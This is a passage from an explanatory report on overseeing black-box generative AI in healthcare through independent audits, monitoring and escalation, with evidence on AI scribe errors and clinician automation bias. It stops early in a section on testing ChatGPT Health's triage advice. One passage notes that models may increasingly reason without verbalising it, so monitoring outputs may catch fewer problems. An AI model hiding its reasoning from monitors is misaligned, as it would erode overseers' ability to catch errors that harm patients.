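# Overseeing generative AI in medicine without seeing inside it: independent audits, monitoring after deployment and escalation to experts

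## Overseeing a model that cannot be inspected

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech in response to a request. In medicine it is mostly large language models, which take in text and produce more text. Hospitals, clinics and telehealth companies use them for a growing amount of everyday work, such as drafting a doctor's reply to a patient's message, turning the record of a visit into a note for the file, or condensing a long medical history into a page. Some systems give advice, for instance by suggesting a diagnosis to a clinician or a level of urgency to a patient. In a few places AI makes the decision, as in a Utah state programme that lets it renew certain prescriptions.

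Before generative AI, hospitals used AI mainly to predict. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) separates predictive AI, which estimates the risk of a future event such as sepsis, from generative AI, which extracts, summarises and communicates information. Staff can later compare a risk score, which is a single number, with what happened to the patient. A drafted message is harder to supervise because it can go wrong in many ways at once. It may contain a hallucination, meaning content presented as fact without support in the source material, or an omission, meaning clinically relevant content that the model left out. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that fluent text can also build on a false premise or convey more certainty than the evidence allows.

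A hospital that buys a generative AI system usually cannot find out why it produced a particular sentence. Such a system is commonly called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. People therefore have to supervise it from the outside. An independent audit is a structured test by people who neither built the system nor profit from its use. Post-deployment monitoring repeatedly measures the system's behaviour and effects while patients depend on it. Escalation passes a case from the AI to a qualified human.

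### Why nobody can trace an answer to its reasons

A language model processes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. It converts each piece into a long list of numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each piece that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The arithmetic depends on numerical settings called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the model predicts a huge collection of example text more accurately. Programmers did not write a rule for when chest pain needs an ambulance, and such a rule cannot be found in any single parameter.

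Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studies these intermediate numbers, known as activations. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain and describes them as similarly hard to decode. According to the introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research site of Anthropic's interpretability team, "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to large language models.

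A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because a company owns it and keeps it private (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Commercial language models are usually black boxes for both reasons. The hospital sends text to the vendor's servers and receives text back, often without seeing the model's parameters, its training data or the standing instructions that the vendor adds to each request.

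The same question can also produce different replies on two occasions, because most systems choose each next piece of text partly at random, in proportion to its probability. One different word early in a reply can change everything after it. Baydili and colleagues note that outputs vary with the wording and context of the request too. A clinician who repeats a question to check the answer is drawing a second sample from the same model, so agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that either is right.

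The vendor controls updates to the model. Handler (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*, summarises the report of an expert summit that the medical journal JAMA convened. Handler writes that developers may update a sepsis algorithm weekly and that a generative model can change daily, so a tool may have changed by the time a conventional clinical trial of it ends. Performance can also change without an update, because the patients or the clinical practice around the model have changed. Change in performance over time is called drift.

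### Access, explanation and documentation

Algorithmic transparency means having access to a model's workings and understanding them. People who ask for it may want different things, and a hospital can obtain one without getting closer to the others.

Access to a model means the ability to run it freely and examine its parameters. Some developers publish the parameters of their language models for anyone to download. A hospital that installs one of these models has full access: it can freeze the version, run as many tests as it can and keep patient data on its own machines. It still cannot explain why the model gave a certain answer, because the parameters are billions of unlabelled numbers. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, presents the opposite problem. The company keeps the formula secret, but Rudin observes that, judging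 by its documentation, people could understand it if the company released it.

An explanation of an output is an account of why the input led to it. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* (2022) argues that explaining a system's entire decision process is neither feasible nor necessary, and that an explanation can instead name the main factors behind a prediction or the ones that decisively affected it. This works fairly well for a yes-or-no decision. If a system refuses to renew a prescription, for example, the decisive factor might be a recent blood pressure reading. It is much less clear what a list of factors would look like for four paragraphs of advice.

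The most modest of these demands is for information about training and testing, which a vendor can supply without disclosing the model itself. It covers the data the developer used, the patients and tasks in the tests, the results, and the model version they apply to. This information doesn't explain individual answers, but it lets a hospital judge whether the evidence extends to its own patients. Handler notes, for example, that a sepsis alert might perform flawlessly in one hospital and fail in another because staffing or workflow differs.

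The field has not settled on its terms, so buyers should read them carefully. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) uses "explainability" for explanations that physicians can understand, "interpretability" for how clear a model's inner workings are, and "transparency" for a process that is clear, reproducible and justified. Under that definition of transparency, a vendor could fairly call a product transparent because its process is well documented, even if neither the vendor nor the customer can explain what the product writes.

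### What audits, monitoring and escalation can observe

Auditors have the advantage of choosing their own inputs. They can present a rare emergency fifty times, although a clinic might see it once a year. They can also change only one detail, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the advice changes. But the results describe one version of the system under test conditions, and auditors working without the vendor's cooperation may not know which version they tested. An audit of outputs alone also doesn't show how a tired nurse reads the advice or whether a patient follows it.

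Monitoring picks up those effects because it takes place during ordinary care, but its results are hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a predictive model that identifies high-risk patients. Staff then intervene and prevent the harm, so the predictions appear wrong even though the system is doing what the hospital wanted. A fall in measured accuracy could also come from drift, a different mix of patients or changes in staff habits. To separate these causes, Poursoltan and colleagues prefer to assign patients at random to care with or without the AI. Where a hospital cannot do that, they suggest designs such as introducing the system in stages and comparing units that have it with units still waiting.

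Few hospitals have the staff or the data for such work. Robert Califf, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went further in the JAMA report that Handler summarises, warning that no American health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in use. The report's contributors proposed a shared national data network, modelled on the one the FDA uses to track drug safety.

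Escalation handles one case at a time, while someone can still help the patient. The system, the patient, a pharmacist or a clinician may start it. For escalation started by the system, Poursoltan and colleagues describe criteria set in advance, based on uncertainty or on listed exceptions. Some predictive models can return "I don't know" when their training data did not adequately represent similar cases. The main weakness of escalation is that some cases that should go to a human never do. Reviewers can use a log of escalated cases to see how often the AI involved a doctor unnecessarily, but the log does not include the cases it failed to escalate. Finding those requires monitoring and auditing, in which someone reads a sample of the conversations the AI handled alone or deliberately sends it difficult test cases.

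### From human in the loop to automation

How much oversight must rely on each mechanism depends on the role people have in relation to the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego define four arrangements, shown in the table as they apply to generative systems.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What the hospital can record | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | Staff work as before; the AI runs in the background and its output has no effect on care | Drafts and summaries, for comparison with a reference answer | Whether the text is accurate and complete enough to show to staff |
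| Human in the loop | A staff member reviews each output and decides whether to use it | Edits, rejections, review time, errors in approved text | Whether the tool changes workload, and whether approved text is safe |
| Human on the loop | The AI acts first; staff review selected cases afterwards | Transcripts, escalations, missed or late escalations, corrections | Whether the right cases reach staff in time |
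| Automated | The AI performs the task and passes on cases that meet fixed criteria | Escalation rate, follow-up work, patient outcomes, safety events | Whether the service stays safe, and how much human work remains |

Silent deployment can show that a system does not work before anyone relies on it. Reviewers score the hidden output by hand or use an AI judge, a second language model that grades the first model's text. Silent deployment cannot show whether care improves, because nobody acts on the output.

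Hospitals that have clinicians review AI drafts collect a great deal of data on what the clinicians do with each draft, but much of it is ambiguous. A doctor who sends a draft unchanged may have found it excellent or may have barely read it. The second is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. High concordance, meaning that the AI and the clinician reach the same decision in most cases, is ambiguous in the same way. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors. They recommend that hospitals adjudicate disagreements before counting them as AI errors.

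Staff can rarely review conversations with patients in advance, because no clinician is present in each one. The human therefore moves onto the loop, and the main concern becomes how soon review happens. A review the next morning is soon enough for a muddled appointment but too late for a patient whose chest pain the system mistook for indigestion. In the automated arrangement, staff no longer routinely review selected actions, and safety depends mostly on the escalation rules. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore want hospitals to establish those rules beforehand, possibly during a period with a human on the loop. They do not think every hospital should progress through the four arrangements, and they think a human in the loop may permanently remain the right choice for many uses.

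### Whether testing can replace explanation

This report has so far assumed that observing a system from the outside can justify relying on it. Philosophers, physicians and computer scientists have debated this assumption for years, mostly with predictive models in mind.

HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues distinguish interpretable AI from explainable AI. An interpretable model uses a function simple enough for people to read. Explainable AI still uses a black box to make the decision, but adds a second, readable function that approximates its outputs. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) lists the usual tools of explainable AI, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and the techniques LIME and SHAP, which score how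 much each input contributed to the result.

Those who would rely on testing point to medicine's history. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and psychiatrists have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have led to harm. Surgeons favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that many expected to protect them, but they developed more cancer than the control group and more of them died. Nobody can inspect an experienced doctor's judgement either, because the doctor weighs age, other illnesses and a general impression in ways that a later explanation may not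 reflect. If patients already accept all this, the argument goes, they need proof that an AI system performs a defined task well in patients like them, compared with ordinary care. By this reasoning, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to interpret will miss more diagnoses.

The available explanations are also poor. Many of the arguments against them come from Rudin, who reaches the opposite conclusion about what to do. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%. Saliency maps show which parts of an image the network used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map supporting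 "transverse flute". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds such methods unstable and only loosely faithful to the underlying model. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate the black box, but argues that they can still improve users' working understanding of it, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A hospital could test part of this argument by giving the explanations to some of its staff but not others, and comparing how many of the AI's errors each group catches.

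Rudin recommends building models that need no explanation instead of trying to explain black boxes. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data such as age, diagnoses and test results. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, it predicted rearrest no better than three rules about age, sex and previous offences. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

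A computer can find short rule lists of this kind by looking for the model that makes the following sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ discourages complexity. At λ = 0.01, an additional rule is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, though Rudin reports that her group's algorithm solved the Florida problem in under a minute. The results resemble the point scores that physicians have drawn up by hand for decades. Rudin also proposes a legal ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require vendors to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

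A study of models that predicted deaths from pneumonia illustrates the disagreement between the two camps. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that the most accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saves many of them. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing answer that the network was right about patients who receive standard care. They say the error would be using it to predict how ill these patients would become without that care, a use nobody had validated. They add that a readable model can lead people to mistake its associations for causes.

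This reply is fair but incomplete, because a test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the network's accuracy without revealing the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. Rudin describes a similar case, in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their x-ray network was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which describes the equipment rather than the disease. Testers check for the problems they think of, and inspecting a model is one way they learn what to check for. A prospective trial might also have exposed the asthma problem, but only by harming some of the patients in it.

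Later papers narrow the question without settling it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares explanation methods, interpretable design and "reliabilism", roughly the view that a good track record is reason enough for trust. Grote finds interpretable design the most promising because opacity makes it harder to know whether a model will work elsewhere and harder for clinicians to work with it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review the arguments on both sides. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but do not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. In their view, the need for an explanation depends heavily on whether a person reviews the output before it affects the patient.

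### What changes when the model writes text

Rudin's mandate applies only where an interpretable model can do the same job. It therefore doesn't cover drafting and summarising, since no list of rules can write a considerate reply to a worried patient. Many clinical products, however, combine writing with a decision. Whether a patient qualifies for a prescription renewal, for example, may depend on a list of permitted drugs, the date of the last visit and a few laboratory results. Explicit rules can make that decision transparently, while the language model handles the conversation. Rudin's mandate still applies to the decision, and a vendor who prefers to use a black box for it should have to show what the black box adds.

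Generative models' outputs are also harder to explain. Methods such as SHAP divide the credit for a single prediction among its inputs, whereas a 200-word reply consists of several hundred predictions, each dependent on the ones before. Users can ask the model for its reasons, but it generates them by the same process of predicting text. They may not match the computation behind the original answer, so Rudin's objection to explanations applies here too.

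Research has not yet made it possible to oversee models by inspecting their internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, as models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

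A reader can check each statement in a generated summary against the patient's record without knowing why the model wrote it, which is not possible with a risk score. Checking takes time that the software was meant to save, and it works less well for advice, because no document contains the right answer.

The case for testing is also somewhat weaker, because its comparison with aspirin and lithium assumes a product that stays the same. Handler notes that a pill is stable once approved, so regulators can evaluate it before it reaches the market. The vendor of a language model can change it at any time, and much of the AI that hospitals use falls outside the FDA's review. A drug's approval also names the condition it treats, while "answering patients' questions" covers most of medicine. Baydili and colleagues caution that a model's ability across many tasks does not automatically make it clinically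 competent in every setting. A test result for a language model therefore applies only to the task and version tested. The test should collect several answers to each question, since one correct answer may be luck, and someone has to repeat it whenever the model or its use changes.

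## Clinicians checking AI-drafted messages and visit notes

Clinics that use generative AI for writing mostly rely on a clinician to correct each draft before sending or signing it. This is easy to set up, since the clinician had to answer the message or write the note anyway. Its value as a safeguard depends on how many of the draft's errors the clinician notices.

### From draft to signature

A patient messages the clinic through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. The software passes the message to a language model, often with parts of the record, and a draft reply appears in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can edit and send the draft or write a new reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. Most of the live pilots used the inbox of Epic, a widely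 used electronic record system, often with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the drafts. Raters often judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' own replies, and sometimes more empathetic. But clinicians in the pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

AI-drafted replies save clinicians little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at NYU in which a draft shortened a reply by about 20 seconds, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* summarises a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which concluded that drafts may add editing work in some cases. Opening the patient's record to check a draft can easily take more than 20 seconds.

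An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it with speech recognition, and uses a language model to draft a structured note for the patient's file. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a system at Stanford Health Care in which the physician records the conversation with a phone app, and within minutes the software fills in four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. A separate section documents that the patient knew about the scribe and that a clinician reviewed the text. Once the physician signs the note, other clinicians read it and may copy from it, so an error can remain in the patient's file for years.

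### What physicians do with wrong advice

The direct way to test clinicians' review is to plant errors and see who catches them. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, ran a simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, some with planted errors. This section does not give its results. The figures below come from experiments on diagnosis, which is a different task.

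*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

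Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole adjusted loss occurred on the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

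The trial is a limited guide to ordinary practice. Half the recommendations in the treatment group were wrong, a much higher rate than a clinic would tolerate, and the cases were fictitious. The physicians also had over 12 minutes per case, far longer than most people spend on a portal message. Their 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduced it.

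Experience does not prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were single categories on a standard scale, so the experiment did not test how clinicians respond to AI-written prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

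*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial that found little sign of specialists copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests the doctors were not copying wholesale, but it does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment. Doctors who write notes from scratch are also less exposed to the machine's text than those who sign drafts.

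### How often scribes get the note wrong

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), they rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% misused something said during the visit, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians judged that errors in 19 drafts (5.3%) could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

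If that rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. The estimate is rough, because the physicians were volunteers who rated fewer drafts than the researchers requested. It may also be low, because physicians can overlook errors when rating drafts, just as they can when signing them.

Other measurements look very different, partly because researchers count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. These rates sound low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, then for a note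 of n sentences:

share of notes with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination (p = 0.0147), about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. About 18% would contain one that could affect care. Errors probably cluster in difficult visits, which would lower both figures, but a vendor could still describe the same product as 98.5% accurate or as wrong in a third of its notes.

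The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations. They found 13,678 possible errors and had two AI models try to refute each important one, which left 618 findings. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard they applied. They found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. They also identified a type of error that earlier classifications did not cover, in which a clinician proposes a treatment and explicitly takes it back, but the note records it as care the patient received.

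*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a competing scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians used the scribes in roughly a third of visits. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX made no significant difference to time, although users of both scribes reported less burnout. Physicians using the scribes rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.7 and 2.8, close to "occasionally". They reported one mild adverse event. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial is good evidence about time and working conditions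 but weak evidence about safety, because physicians could not report inaccuracies they never noticed.

Researchers know less about how often clinicians correct these errors. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, and they left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures do not show how many errors the physicians caught, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns and some edits are only stylistic. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them in the passages they replaced. Clinicians therefore tone down overconfident drafts when they rewrite them, but a comparison limited to rewritten passages cannot show what they should have changed elsewhere.

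### The scribes that Ontario approved

In Ontario, Canada, the procurement agency Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy an AI scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with inaccuracies. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated information, such as blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, or a statement that the doctor found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

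The test conditions also favoured the vendors. They processed the recordings offline and submitted the notes later, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and picked the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a system errs in practice, and vendors may have improved their products since. But the evaluators saw these errors before approval, and the scoring gave them little weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could have received zero for it and still won approval.

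105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the provincial minister responsible for procurement, responded that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Guidelines told doctors to check the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended making that confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to examine with vendors whether this would be feasible in future purchases. Supply Ontario also agreed to set minimum scores but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

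### Why readers miss errors

Lack of time is one reason clinicians may not check drafts and notes carefully. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of generally low-quality studies, which found that scribes moderately reduced documentation work. The reduction is smaller if every physician checks every sentence against what happened during the visit. A clinic that fills the saved time with more patients also takes away time physicians need to read carefully.

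Serious errors are rare enough that attention can lapse. At the Davis rate, a physician who signs 20 notes a day would see about one potentially serious error a day. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) cites decades of research showing that people are unreliable at supervising automated systems for long periods. Fatigue and a heavy workload make supervision harder. A better model might not solve the problem, because someone who has read hundreds of sound drafts has less reason to expect an error in the next one.

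AI drafts are fluent and rarely contain the gaps or question marks that might prompt a reader to ask about a tired colleague's note. Hunton and colleagues argue that a confident answer can make a clinician feel that a question is settled when it is still uncertain, and that a clinician consulting software in private has no colleague there to express doubt. They also observe that clinicians tend to turn to AI for complex or unfamiliar problems, where they are least able to judge the answer.

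Omissions are difficult to catch because the clinician has to remember a missing symptom, whereas a wrong drug is on the page where they can recognise it. Memory fades quickly over a working day. The Davis physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, by which time they might have seen a dozen other patients. Replies to messages are also difficult to check because the relevant facts may be in a part of the record that the clinician hasn't opened. A draft that reassures a patient about a new medicine can seem fine to someone who has forgotten the patient's kidney disease.

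### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to show clinicians the AI's sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a version of this with CORA, an assistant they built that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

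CORA misled physicians mostly when they thought a citation supported its wrong answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought there was one. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions in the second group may also have been harder. Still, the physicians were explicitly checking the sources, and the check often misled them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result for explanations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

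An AI scribe can link each sentence in the note to the moment in the recording that it came from. This should help clinicians catch hallucinations, since they can listen to the passage and check whether anyone said it. It helps much less with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To catch those, the software would have to highlight parts of the conversation that the note leaves out.

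Warning flags have better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models' assessments. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop that planted errors caused in Qazi and colleagues' trial, although the participants and the model differed. The cues were tested together, so it is unclear which one helped. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake,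 the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which could mislead as much as a convincing citation.

Requiring clinicians to confirm that they reviewed a note, as recommended in Ontario, establishes who took responsibility for it and may slow down someone who would otherwise sign without looking. But clinicians click through many prompts a day, and a click doesn't prove that they read the note. A stricter version would make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 23 correct answers after seeing the AI's. For notes and messages, writing a version first would also defeat the purpose of an AI draft.

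Hospitals can at least watch for signs that clinicians are reviewing drafts less carefully. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all. To interpret a rise in unedited notes, someone would have to check a sample of them against the recordings. A hospital could also measure vigilance directly by planting errors in a few drafts, as the experimenters did, provided the software reliably stops those errors from reaching a patient or the record.

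There is some evidence that training prepares physicians to use AI, but less that it protects them from AI's mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which every participant received AI training but only half had access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and both groups took about the same time per case. This shows that trained physicians can benefit from a model, but isolating the effect of the training would require giving the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

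### Compared with clinicians working alone

Supporters of AI drafts can reply that none of the error rates above comes with a fair comparison to clinicians working without AI. Clinicians who write without AI also forget symptoms, copy old information and choose the wrong diagnosis. In the Pakistani trial with an unaided group, the physicians without AI scored so poorly that even advice with frequent errors might have helped them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no unaided group, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

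In that earlier trial, the language model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. On this evidence, human review might even make the result worse. However, written cases favour the model because someone has already collected the relevant facts and written them up clearly. A physician reviewing a real note also knows how the patient looked and what happened at previous visits, but that knowledge doesn't affect the score on a written case.

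Studies of note quality have had conflicting results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note preferred the human versions in all five cases. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech, background noise or masks. The clinicians were also writing for a study, which probably made them more careful than they would be at the end of a clinic.

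Two studies more favourable to AI scribes suggest that the human advantage depends on the setting. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments and gave the AI notes 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* found a modest overall advantage for physicians. In intensive care, *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing documentation. But overall quality scores can hide the main safety concern, because a well-organised note with one invented diagnosis may score higher than a disorganised but entirely accurate note.

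A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning each visit's note to be either drafted by AI and reviewed as usual or written by the clinician alone. Independent clinicians, without knowing how each signed note was written, would compare it with the recording of the visit and count the errors that could harm a patient. They would also score each AI draft from before review and compare it with the signed note to see what the clinician caught. Comparing the two groups' signed notes would show whether using AI makes the notes safer for patients. The same design would work for messages, with the patient's record in place of the recording.

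Such a trial would have to be large, because serious errors are uncommon. Suppose 2% of notes that physicians write alone contain a serious error, compared with 3% of AI notes that they review. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 3,800 notes per group, and more once the analysis allows for each physician contributing many notes. The UCLA physicians used scribes in about 15,000 visits over two months, so a health system can generate enough notes, but paying clinicians to listen to thousands of recordings would be expensive.

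## An outside test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice

No clinician checks a public chatbot's medical advice before the user reads it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature in ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently to seek care. They used only the public website. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in the journal Nature Medicine in February, under the title *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

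### Building a test from inputs and outputs

Auditors first have to decide which use to test. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also presents it as a guide to how urgently to follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested triage on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed.

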